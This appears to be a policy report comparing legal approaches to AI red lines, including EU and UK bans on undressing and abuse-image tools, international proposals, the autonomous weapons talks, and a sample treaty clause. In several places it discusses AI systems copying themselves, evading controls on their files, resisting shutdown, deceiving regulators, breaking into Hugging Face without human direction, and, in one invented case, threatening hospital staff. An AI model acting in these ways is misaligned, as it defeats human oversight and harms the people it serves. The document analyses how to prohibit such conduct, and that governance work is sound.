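A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. Producing the material by accident does not break it, and neither does using a badly protected system lawfully.

Capability alone therefore does not breach the rule. A recital confirms that companies may keep developing systems that can generate images of any kind. An image generator that can draw a realistic body for a medical textbook is lawful if its filters work. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through Parliament, called the rule an "outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act*. That description fits apps built to undress people in photographs, but for general image generators the rule is closer to a safety standard.

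This wording stops the most obvious form of relabelling. If the seller of an undressing app calls it a fashion tool, a regulator can ignore the name and test the app with a photograph of a consenting adult. The wording also suits general-purpose products, because regulators can find a breach without proving a purpose.

Regulators will still have to decide how good the safeguards must be. The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts measures that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose a popular service receives a million prohibited requests a day and blocks 99 per cent of them. It still produces 10,000 images a day, which is hard to call reliable prevention, although its competitors may do no better. An article normally prevails over a recital if the two conflict, but courts could use the recital to decide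 what "reliably" means.

The act covers general-purpose AI models less completely. The bans apply to AI systems, and under the act a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A company that offers a chatbot based on its own model clearly supplies a system, but a developer that publishes only the weights could argue that it does not. The recital mentions open-source releases when it discusses which corrective measures are reasonable, so the legislators expected the bans to reach some of them. But they did not define "significant technical modification", and a developer might claim that removing its model's safeguards through fine-tuning counts as significant, even if it takes only an afternoon. Anyone who then offered the altered model as an undressing service would be a provider with a prohibited purpose.

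Two other gaps come from definitions. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is not a deployer, so the case is a matter for criminal law. The intimate-image ban also leaves out pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. The Grok images that helped bring about the ban included, according to UA.News, fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. Systems that make such pictures would probably remain lawful under the ban.

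### The British offence

Britain took a more traditional approach to AI tools for making child sexual abuse images. Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating such images or making them easier to create. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer a thing made or adapted for that use. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

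A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". This makes it harder to avoid the ban by splitting a system into parts, because even an adapter for an ordinary image model could count as a thing that facilitates making the images.

The relevant purpose is the one for which somebody made or adapted the tool. A person who merely possesses it cannot defend himself by claiming a harmless reason, but he can by proving that he did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it. Makers do not have this defence. The act also protects police work, the intelligence agencies and the media regulator Ofcom. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, ministers can let other organizations possess such tools for testing. The EU's recital goes further by covering red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave,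 wherever national law treats it as legitimate.

The two laws leave different things out:

| Conduct involving child abuse images | EU ban | British offence |
|---|---|---|
| Building a dedicated tool and keeping it unused | Not covered | Covered |
| Possessing a dedicated tool somebody else made | Not covered | Covered |
| Selling a dedicated tool | Covered | Covered |
| Selling a general image generator without adequate safeguards | Covered if the output is foreseeable and reproducible | Probably not covered |
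| Using a general image generator to make the images | Covered for deployers | Not covered by this section, but making the images is already a crime |

The British wording works well against people who train or adapt a model for abuse and share it privately, before anything reaches a market. It is much less effective against a company that releases a general image generator and neglects its filters, because nobody made the product for abuse. Britain could close the gap with a separate duty to install safeguards.

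The offence was still not in force in August 2026. The bill became law on 29 April, but section 72 did not take effect then, and the official online text, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still marked it as "prospective" in August. The same act creates an offence for tools that generate intimate images, and both offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke (2026).

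### Named and unnamed risks in the Code of Practice

The EU combines a short list with an open-ended duty for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, but it doesn't name them. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and analyse any that they find.

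Suppose testers discover that copies of a model can coordinate their bids and drive up electricity prices across a country. A signatory could not ignore this just because it may not fit any of the four named risks. The open-ended duty therefore limits substitution, while naming the risks prevents a company from deciding that, for example, biological weapons are not worth testing for.

The weakness is that companies search for the risks themselves, and a company that doesn't search hard will identify few risks that the code doesn't name. The code partly guards against this by having signatories consider information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so the code contains no red line that applies equally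 to everyone.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. The European Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 and must show another adequate way of meeting them.

A larger gap is that these duties apply only to models that companies place on the EU market. They may therefore not have covered the unreleased main model in the Hugging Face break-in, even though the incident involved both cyberattacks and loss of control.

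### Enforcement up to December 2026

Breaches of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as "highly fragmented and decentralized". National authorities carry out most of it. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has been responsible for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms. Grok on X falls into both categories. The AI Office can demand documents, inspect offices and impose daily penalties on companies that don't cooperate. The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026.

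Many national authorities were not ready for the new bans. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed regulators fifteen months after the deadline, and that appointments in eleven countries were temporary. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on 2 December, the first day of the ban. A first-day result is weak evidence of how well the ban will work later, but the operators evidently felt no need to close in advance.

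The Commission first acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It also published draft guidelines on the new bans, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Victims can go directly to court without waiting for regulators.

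Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the ban should at least force large companies to think more about safeguards. That seems likely, because they have European offices and revenue to lose. The operator of a small website outside the EU has neither, so regulators may have more success with the app stores, search engines and payment companies that bring it customers.

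## Proposed international AI red lines and the talks on autonomous weapons

An international agreement could oblige governments outside the EU to act against the undressing websites that European regulators struggle to reach. Scientists and campaigners have proposed several international agreements on AI, and governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Most of these proposals would forbid a capability, a behaviour or an effect such as financial loss, and few rely mainly on a purpose test.

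### The Dialogues' five red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting in Beijing that March, contains five red lines and describes the list as non-exhaustive:

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Type of ban |
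|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Capability |
| Power seeking | Take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | Behaviour |
| Weapon development | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Effect, with a purpose test borrowed from the conventions |
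| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Capability, measured by effect |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | Capability |

The words "be able to" make three of these bans very strict because they prohibit a capability rather than a behaviour. A system that could copy itself would be unlawful even if it never did so. Many AI agents can already run commands on a computer, and copying a model only requires copying files, so this red line probably has to mean that a system cannot get around the controls on its own files. Companies may also already have models that cross the red line on cyberattacks, depending on how serious the losses must be, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without human direction.

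A ban on an effect requires comparing results with and without the AI model. Suppose that 100 chemistry students try to plan the production of a nerve agent using only a search engine, and five succeed. Another 100 also have an AI model, and 20 succeed. These invented results would show that the model helps, but the statement sets no threshold for a "substantial" increase. Its reference to the two conventions also makes purpose relevant again. A model that helps a defence laboratory make a few grams of nerve agent for testing gas masks does not help anyone violate the chemical convention.

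The other four lines depend on the fifth, because a model that hides its capabilities will pass the tests for them. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers. It also calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing or capability. These thresholds would work somewhat like the chemical schedules, since crossing one would trigger a duty to report.

### The Global Call and its critics

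The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It was launched on 22 September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. The call itself names no red lines. The organisers published eight examples separately, without committing the campaign to any of them:

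| Example of what to prohibit | Type of ban |
|---|---|
| Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI | Purpose |
| Using weapons to kill people without meaningful human control | Purpose |
| Using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance | Purpose |
| Systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human | Behaviour |
| Uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability |
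| Systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction | Effect |
| Systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation | Capability |
| Systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control | Capability |

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the purposes it permits, while the three purpose-based bans discussed here list the purposes they forbid and allow all others. A government could therefore try to evade a ban by relabeling mass surveillance as traffic management.

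In an online discussion with the organisers, one critic objected that almost none of the examples was a red line, because a red line needs an identifiable threshold and crossing it should lead to drastic action. AI systems already impersonate people and assist with mass surveillance, and some arguably already make weapons development easier. The critic wrote three absurd red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a large part of the population, and could not see how they differed in form from the real ones. The critic also feared that people had signed the call with very different rules in mind.

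An organiser replied that the call was a first step and that finding the best red lines would be the second. A technical body could set exact thresholds and update them without reopening the treaty. The organiser accepted that the thresholds might be arbitrary, and compared them to safety limits in nuclear power and aviation, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. One of the more precise examples in the reply came from OpenAI's safety framework. If a model could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and could sustain that pace for several months, OpenAI would halt the model's development until adequate safeguards existed.

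The critic is right about the published wording, but the organiser is right that an arbitrary threshold can be clear. Nothing important changes when a factory's output of a Schedule 2 precursor rises from 999 to 1,001 kilograms, but the convention's 1-tonne threshold works because everyone measures kilograms the same way. Experts have no comparable way to measure an AI model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and they could easily disagree about what counts as a new generation of models.

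The technical body would also need more power than the reply suggests, because the AI thresholds would determine what is banned, while the chemical thresholds determine who files a declaration. Governments argued for more than a year about which nerve agents to add to a schedule, so they would probably be slow to let experts outlaw a valuable AI model. With weeks left in 2026, governments have not reached the agreement that the campaign asked for.

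### The Athens workshop

The Future Society, a non-profit that helped launch the call, held a workshop in London in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable. At the workshop, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed more specific red lines. The Future Society's 2026 follow-up report, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, presents ideas that gathered notable support but warns that they were not a consensus.

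Some of the most concrete proposals restrict what people connect to a model. Advanced models would have no direct control over power grids, large financial services or the computers they run on. They could recommend actions, but a human would have to carry them out. Inspectors could check much of this by looking at a system's permissions, as OPCW inspectors check the size of reaction vessels. But participants worried that a capable model might find a way around the restrictions or persuade a person to act for it.

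The workshop's red line on weapons is much less precise. It would stop models from producing formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that somebody could use to make a chemical or biological weapon. Taken literally, it would stop an AI chemistry tutor from writing the formula for chlorine. The proposal also refers to helping "malicious actors", so somebody would still have to judge the user's purpose.

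Several participants preferred to extend the existing weapons conventions to AI through court cases, because a new treaty might be weaker. This would avoid years of negotiation, but a court might decline to extend the conventions because their definitions do not fit AI software well.

On personal data, the experts discussed a red line that would reject purpose tests altogether. It would refuse "intent-based justifications" for collecting data about users and whole populations, on the grounds that they make it too easy for companies to sideline people's rights, which is the familiar worry about relabelling. Participants had no easy answer on self-improvement either, because companies already use AI to help build better AI and there is no natural place to draw a line.

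### Draft treaties that count calculations

Some draft treaties limit the number of calculations used to train a model, which mostly avoids the need to judge purposes and behaviours. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed that governments prohibit all AI systems, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules.

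Developers cannot evade such a limit by relabelling, because the limit applies equally to a hospital and an army. They can work out in advance whether a training run would break it. The main way around it is to use better algorithms, which is a form of substitution. Suppose a dangerous model takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁴ FLOP and stay within the limit. Miotti expected this and provided for yearly reviews to lower the thresholds.

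*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and would restrict research into better algorithms. Such research would be much harder to police than large data centres, because researchers can come up with ideas anywhere. The draft has the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. Monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

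The draft also limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models have open weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but might prevent large modifications. The limit would do little to prevent small ones, such as removing a model's safeguards.

Experts disagree on where to set the computing limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares proposals from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the loosest allows 10,000 times as many calculations as the strictest. Besides limiting computing, Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", however little computing they need. This last clause would cover a dangerous model trained with better algorithms, but officials would have to measure what the model can do, which the computing limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

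### The ban on blinding lasers

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, has separate protocols for different weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Governments agreed on the laser protocol in 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely.

Article 1 bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to people wearing glasses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from an object to see what a person with normal vision can see from 200 feet.

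Lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle people remain legal. The protocol also does not prohibit blinding that is an incidental effect of lawful use. If soldiers aim a laser at a tank's optical sight and the beam blinds the gunner, they have not necessarily broken the ban, although they must take all feasible precautions against blinding people.

A state could exploit this exception by describing a blinding laser as a weapon against sensors. An engineer could test that claim by checking whether the laser's power and wavelength suit the stated job, but the protocol has no inspectors. It also does not ban making or keeping blinding lasers. The chemical convention applies the same design test to gas shells. The test would work less well for drones, because new software can change how a drone chooses targets without changing its construction.

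### How the autonomous weapons talks define their subject

From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts met under the CCW to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems. In December 2025, the group's working text, *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), described these weapons as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. This description does not copy the laser protocol's test, and it still covers a system if a human sets the parameters for its targets.

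An earlier version mentioned only selecting and engaging targets, not identifying them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the choice of functions among the most debated issues of one session in 2025. If a weapon has to perform all three tasks for the rules to apply, a government might have a person identify targets and argue that the weapon is not covered, which would be a kind of splitting.

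The group adopted its final text on 5 September 2026. Just beforehand, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained how to read the description. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said that it depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. So if a weapon can pick out and attack trucks, a government cannot take it out of the description by saying that it was built to shoot down missiles.

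Many drones used in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones (2026). If the software can only follow the tank an operator picked, the drone is probably outside the description because a human selected the target. If the software can choose another tank when the first one drives away, the drone probably fits the description, even on flights where it doesn't switch targets.

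In den Bosch also distinguished a specific group of targets from a category. An officer who sends a missile at a particular column of tanks has chosen the group. If she sends it to attack any tank in a valley, the missile selects its target from a category and so falls within the description.

### Bans by effect and by category

The description only identifies which weapons the rules apply to, as the term "toxic chemical" does in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A weapon that fits it is not necessarily illegal. The convention's ban depends on purpose, while the bans discussed in these talks have mainly depended on effect.

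The July 2026 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if their effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported this but also wanted to ban a whole category of autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed outlawing the development and use of those "designed or used" so that people trigger them, or with target profiles that represent people. The ICRC argued that such weapons would put civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk in almost any realistic battle.

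For example, a sentry gun that fires at anyone who enters an empty strip of desert could be lawful under the ban by effect if commanders can be confident that no civilians will come near and that the gun will recognise a surrender. The ICRC's category ban would make it unlawful everywhere. That ban would be much easier to apply, because nobody would have to predict the gun's effects, but it would also rule out any safe uses.

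The category ban would not cover a drone that attacks vehicles, so the ICRC also proposed limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. An army might lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the drone arrives.

Neither ICRC proposal was in the July draft, and the final September text was weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the September text restricts systems that cannot comply with the laws of war, but no longer refers to design and development or to predictability and reliability. It says states including Russia and the United States were responsible for weakening the text. A treaty based on this text might therefore limit how armies use these weapons without stopping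 anyone from building them, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Governments are harder to sort by the kind of ban they want, because most of the public argument has been about whether the rules should be binding. Türkiye accepted the text only on the understanding that it created no new obligations, which favours a ban by effect based on existing law. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Seventy-six states supported negotiations on a binding treaty by September, but some might accept one without the ICRC's category ban.

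### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties took up the group's text at a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so any party could block a decision. Russian objections over procedure also caused several meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

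After talking through the night, the delegates agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a vote at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee the month before.

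That level of support would have been more than enough at the OPCW, which can decide by a two-thirds majority. In the CCW, the states with the most advanced weapons can keep the text weak or optional until 2028. Moving the talks elsewhere would not necessarily change what their armies do, because they might ignore a treaty adopted without them.

### The Paris call and the US–China dialogue

Another initiative concerns AI more generally. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France announced a call on AI and international security, supported by several governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Libnanews (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models. They also supported independent tests for malicious use and loss of control, with a public directory of non-sensitive results.

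These are mostly duties to test and report, and do not require anyone to decide which systems to prohibit. The promise about interrupting models comes closest to a red line, since it resembles the Global Call's example about systems that people cannot shut down. But the French announcement had no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

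In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, Axios reported. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments can warn each other about an AI system that has escaped control without first agreeing on which systems to ban. They would still need a shared understanding of what counts as an incident, because otherwise one government might treat an event as a failed test while the other regards it as an emergency.

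## A purpose test with annexed lists for AI: design, objections and test cases

The AI red lines proposed so far mostly ban capabilities, behaviours or effects. Governments could instead copy the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a general ban based on purpose with an annex that triggers reporting. They would also have to ban some behaviours, because the break-in at Hugging Face did serious harm even though nobody had a prohibited purpose.

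### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this report's own illustration. No government or campaign has proposed it.

> 1. No party shall develop, hold, supply or use a hazardous AI system, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, except for permitted purposes, and then only while the system's recipients, training, safeguards and scale of use are consistent with those purposes.
> 2. A hazardous AI system is one that, alone or with other systems, can substantially help to kill large numbers of people or to disable services on which their lives depend.
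> 3. Permitted purposes are research, medicine, industry, education and other peaceful purposes, and protection against the harms in paragraph 2. Each person is responsible for the copies, accounts and tasks they control.
> 4. Regardless of intent, no party shall allow an AI system under its jurisdiction to enter a computer without the owner's permission, to copy itself without its operator's approval, or to resist being shut down. The operator must stop and report any such behaviour at once, and must report any other dangerous behaviour that nobody directed.
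> 5. Anyone who develops or holds a system with a capability named in the Annex must declare it and let the treaty's inspectors evaluate it.
> 6. The Annex does not define what this article prohibits.

Paragraph 1 adapts the exception in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, replacing types and quantities with four things that inspectors could check for an AI system. As in the chemical treaty, the holder has to meet both conditions. A company that gave a model without safeguards to 5,000 anonymous customers would be in breach, even if it sincerely wanted to help researchers.

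Paragraph 2 does not require the owner of a spam filter to justify it. The definition depends on what a system can do, so it covers dangerous systems not listed in the Annex. The words "alone or with other systems" prevent a developer from avoiding the definition by splitting a dangerous capability between two models. The paragraph does not cover a single poisoning, which remains a matter for ordinary criminal law.

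Under paragraph 3, each actor is responsible for what it controls, so one customer's crime does not make every copy of a model a banned weapon. The paragraph has no general exception for military work, and governments would certainly ask for one. The Future Society reports that participants in its workshop expected governments and AI companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough. A narrower exception could follow the chemical treaty, which lets armies use poisonous rocket fuel because they use it as fuel, not as a poison. Under such an exception, an army could use a hazardous model to schedule lorry repairs but not to plan an epidemic.

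Paragraph 4 is the addition to the chemical model. Its duty to stop and report applies to every operator, but national law could reserve penalties for operators who were careless or hid what happened. As written, the paragraph would also bar an intelligence agency from using AI to break into foreign computers. Governments that do this would probably refuse to sign unless the drafters limited the part on break-ins to those nobody had ordered.

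### Three tiers in the Annex

The chemical schedules sort substances mainly by how much lawful use they have, and an AI annex could do the same with capabilities:

| Tier | What belongs in it | Sample entry | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous capabilities with few lawful uses | Can design a new nerve agent or pathogen and give a trained scientist a workable plan for making it | Declare within 14 days; inspectors evaluate the system and its security before anyone else gets access; no publication of the weights |
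| B | Dangerous capabilities with many lawful uses | Can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human direction | Declare 30 days before release; independent evaluation; records of customers who get full access |
| C | Capabilities of ordinary products that may be early signs of danger | Can complete, without help, a software project that would take a skilled person a week | Declare once a year; inspectors evaluate a sample |

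The 14 days in Tier A would start when the developer learned of the capability or had reason to suspect it. Otherwise developers could postpone the duty by not testing.

Each entry describes only a result, not the method a system uses to achieve it. A developer therefore cannot escape an entry by changing a model's architecture or using a better algorithm, which is the usual way around a limit on computing power. Each entry does need a test, however. A technical manual could set the conditions for each test, and experts could revise the manual without a vote of the parties.

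Tier C resembles the registration that IDAIS proposes. IDAIS also wants governments to be able to stop people from distributing and operating dangerous models. The Annex bans publishing Tier A weights but otherwise leaves this to paragraph 1.

### Amending the Annex

The entry for the Salisbury Novichok took effect 600 days after the formal proposal and 27 months after the attack.

AI models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top place on this index, for a median of about seven weeks. That period also lasted roughly 27 months. If diplomats had spent it negotiating a restriction on the leading model of February 2024, 16 other models would have led the index by the time they finished.

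The comparison exaggerates the problem in two ways. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error, and says that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only clear differences. More importantly, a new leading model does not necessarily have a new kind of dangerous capability. An annex that named models would be obsolete within months, but one that described capabilities might need only a few new entries a year. The rapid turnover mainly shows how many evaluations inspectors would have to do.

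Even so, 600 days is too long to wait for an entry on a capability that companies are already selling. A faster procedure could have four steps:

1. Any party, or the treaty's own technical staff, proposes an entry.
2. Within 14 days, a standing panel of experts reports on whether the capability exists and how to test for it.
3. If two-thirds of the panel agree, the entry takes effect provisionally 30 days later.
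4. The entry lapses after a year unless the parties confirm it by a two-thirds vote. No party can veto it or has to ratify it.

A new entry could therefore take effect in 44 days, slightly less than the median time a model spends in the lead. Letting the staff propose entries would avoid waiting for a state to act, which delayed the Novichok listing.

Governments would be reluctant to let experts bind them. They might accept it here because a provisional entry would add only reporting, evaluation and a temporary ban on publishing Tier A weights. The parties would have to vote on changes to the purpose test or the banned behaviours, but that vote should not require consensus. After the November talks on autonomous weapons ended without binding rules, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "diplomats are very slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks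 on AI killer robots* (2026).

Drafters could also avoid some amendments by agreeing on the next step in advance. The Future Society's participants suggested capability milestones that automatically trigger stricter restrictions. For example, the sample Tier C entry could add a second limit beyond its one week, so that a system able to complete a three-month project without help would move to Tier B.

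### Six cases

Six invented cases show how the three approaches differ. Here, the list-only treaty bans the three behaviours in paragraph 4 and every system with a Tier A capability. The purpose-only treaty contains paragraphs 1 to 3, and the combined structure is the whole clause.

| Case | List only | Purpose test only | Combined structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's vaccine-design model could also design a more dangerous virus | Banned | Lawful | Lawful if declared and evaluated |
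| A defence ministry removes the safeguards from a model that can design nerve agents, and says it is testing gas detectors | Banned | Lawful if the claim is true and the details fit it | The same, but the ministry must also declare the model |
| A customer uses a general-purpose model with a Tier B hacking capability to plan an attack on a city's water supply | No breach | The customer is in breach | The customer is in breach, and the company must have kept records |
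| A company training a model to write software finds that it can also design nerve agents | The company is in breach | Lawful, with nothing to report | Lawful if declared within 14 days |
| Agents that order hospital supplies start threatening staff who question them, though nobody told them to | No breach | No breach | No breach, but the operator must report it |
| A government links a model that designs poisons to another that plans how to make them, in order to develop a weapon | No breach | The government is in breach | The government is in breach, and must also declare the linked system |

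The list-only treaty bans the vaccine model because the laboratory's purpose is irrelevant under a list. Supporters of a list could reply that a thief might steal the weights, and the laboratory's good intentions would then be no protection. This is a serious objection, and a purpose test alone does not deal with it well. Under the combined structure, the laboratory can keep its model after inspectors check its security.

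Each of the three approaches gives a different result for the defence ministry. The list treats an honest ministry and a dishonest one alike. Under the purpose test alone, other governments would have to discover the model and then show that the gas detectors were an excuse. Under the combined structure, hiding the model is a breach whatever the ministry wants it for. If the ministry declares the model, inspectors can check the details against its claimed purpose. Two copies on an isolated computer, with records of detector tests, would fit that purpose, but a connection to a chemical plant would not. A ministry prepared to lie about its purpose may also leave the model out of its declaration.

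The list does not cover the attack on the water supply because the model has no Tier A capability. Adding hacking to the banned list would cover it, but security firms could no longer use the model to find flaws before criminals do. The purpose test covers the customer, and the Tier B records give investigators a better chance of identifying him.

The software company did not plan to make a model that could design nerve agents. Under the list-only treaty, it breaks the ban as soon as the capability appears, perhaps weeks before anybody notices. It would therefore have a strong reason to avoid testing its models or to keep quiet about the results. The purpose test alone is too lenient, since it lets the company keep the discovery to itself. The combined structure gives the company a lawful way to report the capability.

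None of the three approaches bans the hospital agents' threats, which nobody intended and no drafter foresaw. The report that paragraph 4 requires would at least tell governments what had happened. They could add threats to the banned behaviours at their next conference, but changing the ban itself would take much longer than 44 days. Until then, the hospital and its supplier would have to rely on national safety law. A general ban on "dangerous behaviour" would avoid the delay, but it would be too vague for operators to tell in advance what it covered.

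In the last case, neither model can both design a poison and plan its production, so neither appears on the list. The purpose test covers the government that linked them, much as the chemical treaty covers the separate parts of a binary munition. Under the purpose test, a drug company could lawfully link the same two models to develop medicines, but under the combined structure it would have to declare the linked system. The two suppliers may know nothing about each other's products, so the duty to declare has to fall on whoever links the models.

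### Vague wording and honest researchers

Lawyers would object that words such as "substantial help" in paragraph 2 are too vague. A developer cannot tell whether a model that raises a terrorist's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent gives substantial help, and people should be able to know what the law forbids before they break it. An American judge rejected a charge under the drug analogue law for this reason in 1992.

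More precise wording would help, but governments struggle to agree on it. In the talks on autonomous weapons, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states wanted to delete it, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, warns that without clear, measurable definitions, a company can reinterpret the limits to allow its next, more powerful model.

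The expert panel could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples and answering questions from developers before they train a model. If a company described its plans honestly, governments should not punish it for following the panel's advice, even if the panel later changes its mind. Prison sentences should require proof that the person knew what the system was for. The consequences should be mild in the borderline cases that remain. *AI Red Lines* mentions a range of responses that starts with taxes.

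The burden on researchers is harder to reduce. Suppose a university team alters 200 copies of an open model in a year to learn which changes make it dangerous. If the team had to declare each copy and wait for inspectors, it would probably give up, and the public would learn less about the risks. When the United States listed all fentanyl-related substances, it created a similar problem for scientists looking for antidotes.

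A single yearly declaration could cover the whole research programme, as long as the team worked on isolated computers and did not share the altered copies with anyone outside the team. The chemical treaty makes a similar allowance for small laboratories. The ban on publishing Tier A weights would still make it harder for other scientists to check the team's results. I think that is acceptable for models that can design a nerve agent, but a similar ban would not be acceptable for Tier C, which may soon include most useful software assistants.

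### When people mistake the Annex for the ban

Paragraph 6 is there because people easily mistake a list for the ban, as the Canadian government did with the chemical schedules and the Arms Control Association did in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

The chemical annex contains a sentence much like paragraph 6, and governments still neglected unlisted chemicals. AI companies would be even more tempted to treat the Annex as complete, because they could tell customers that a model with no listed capability was "treaty compliant".

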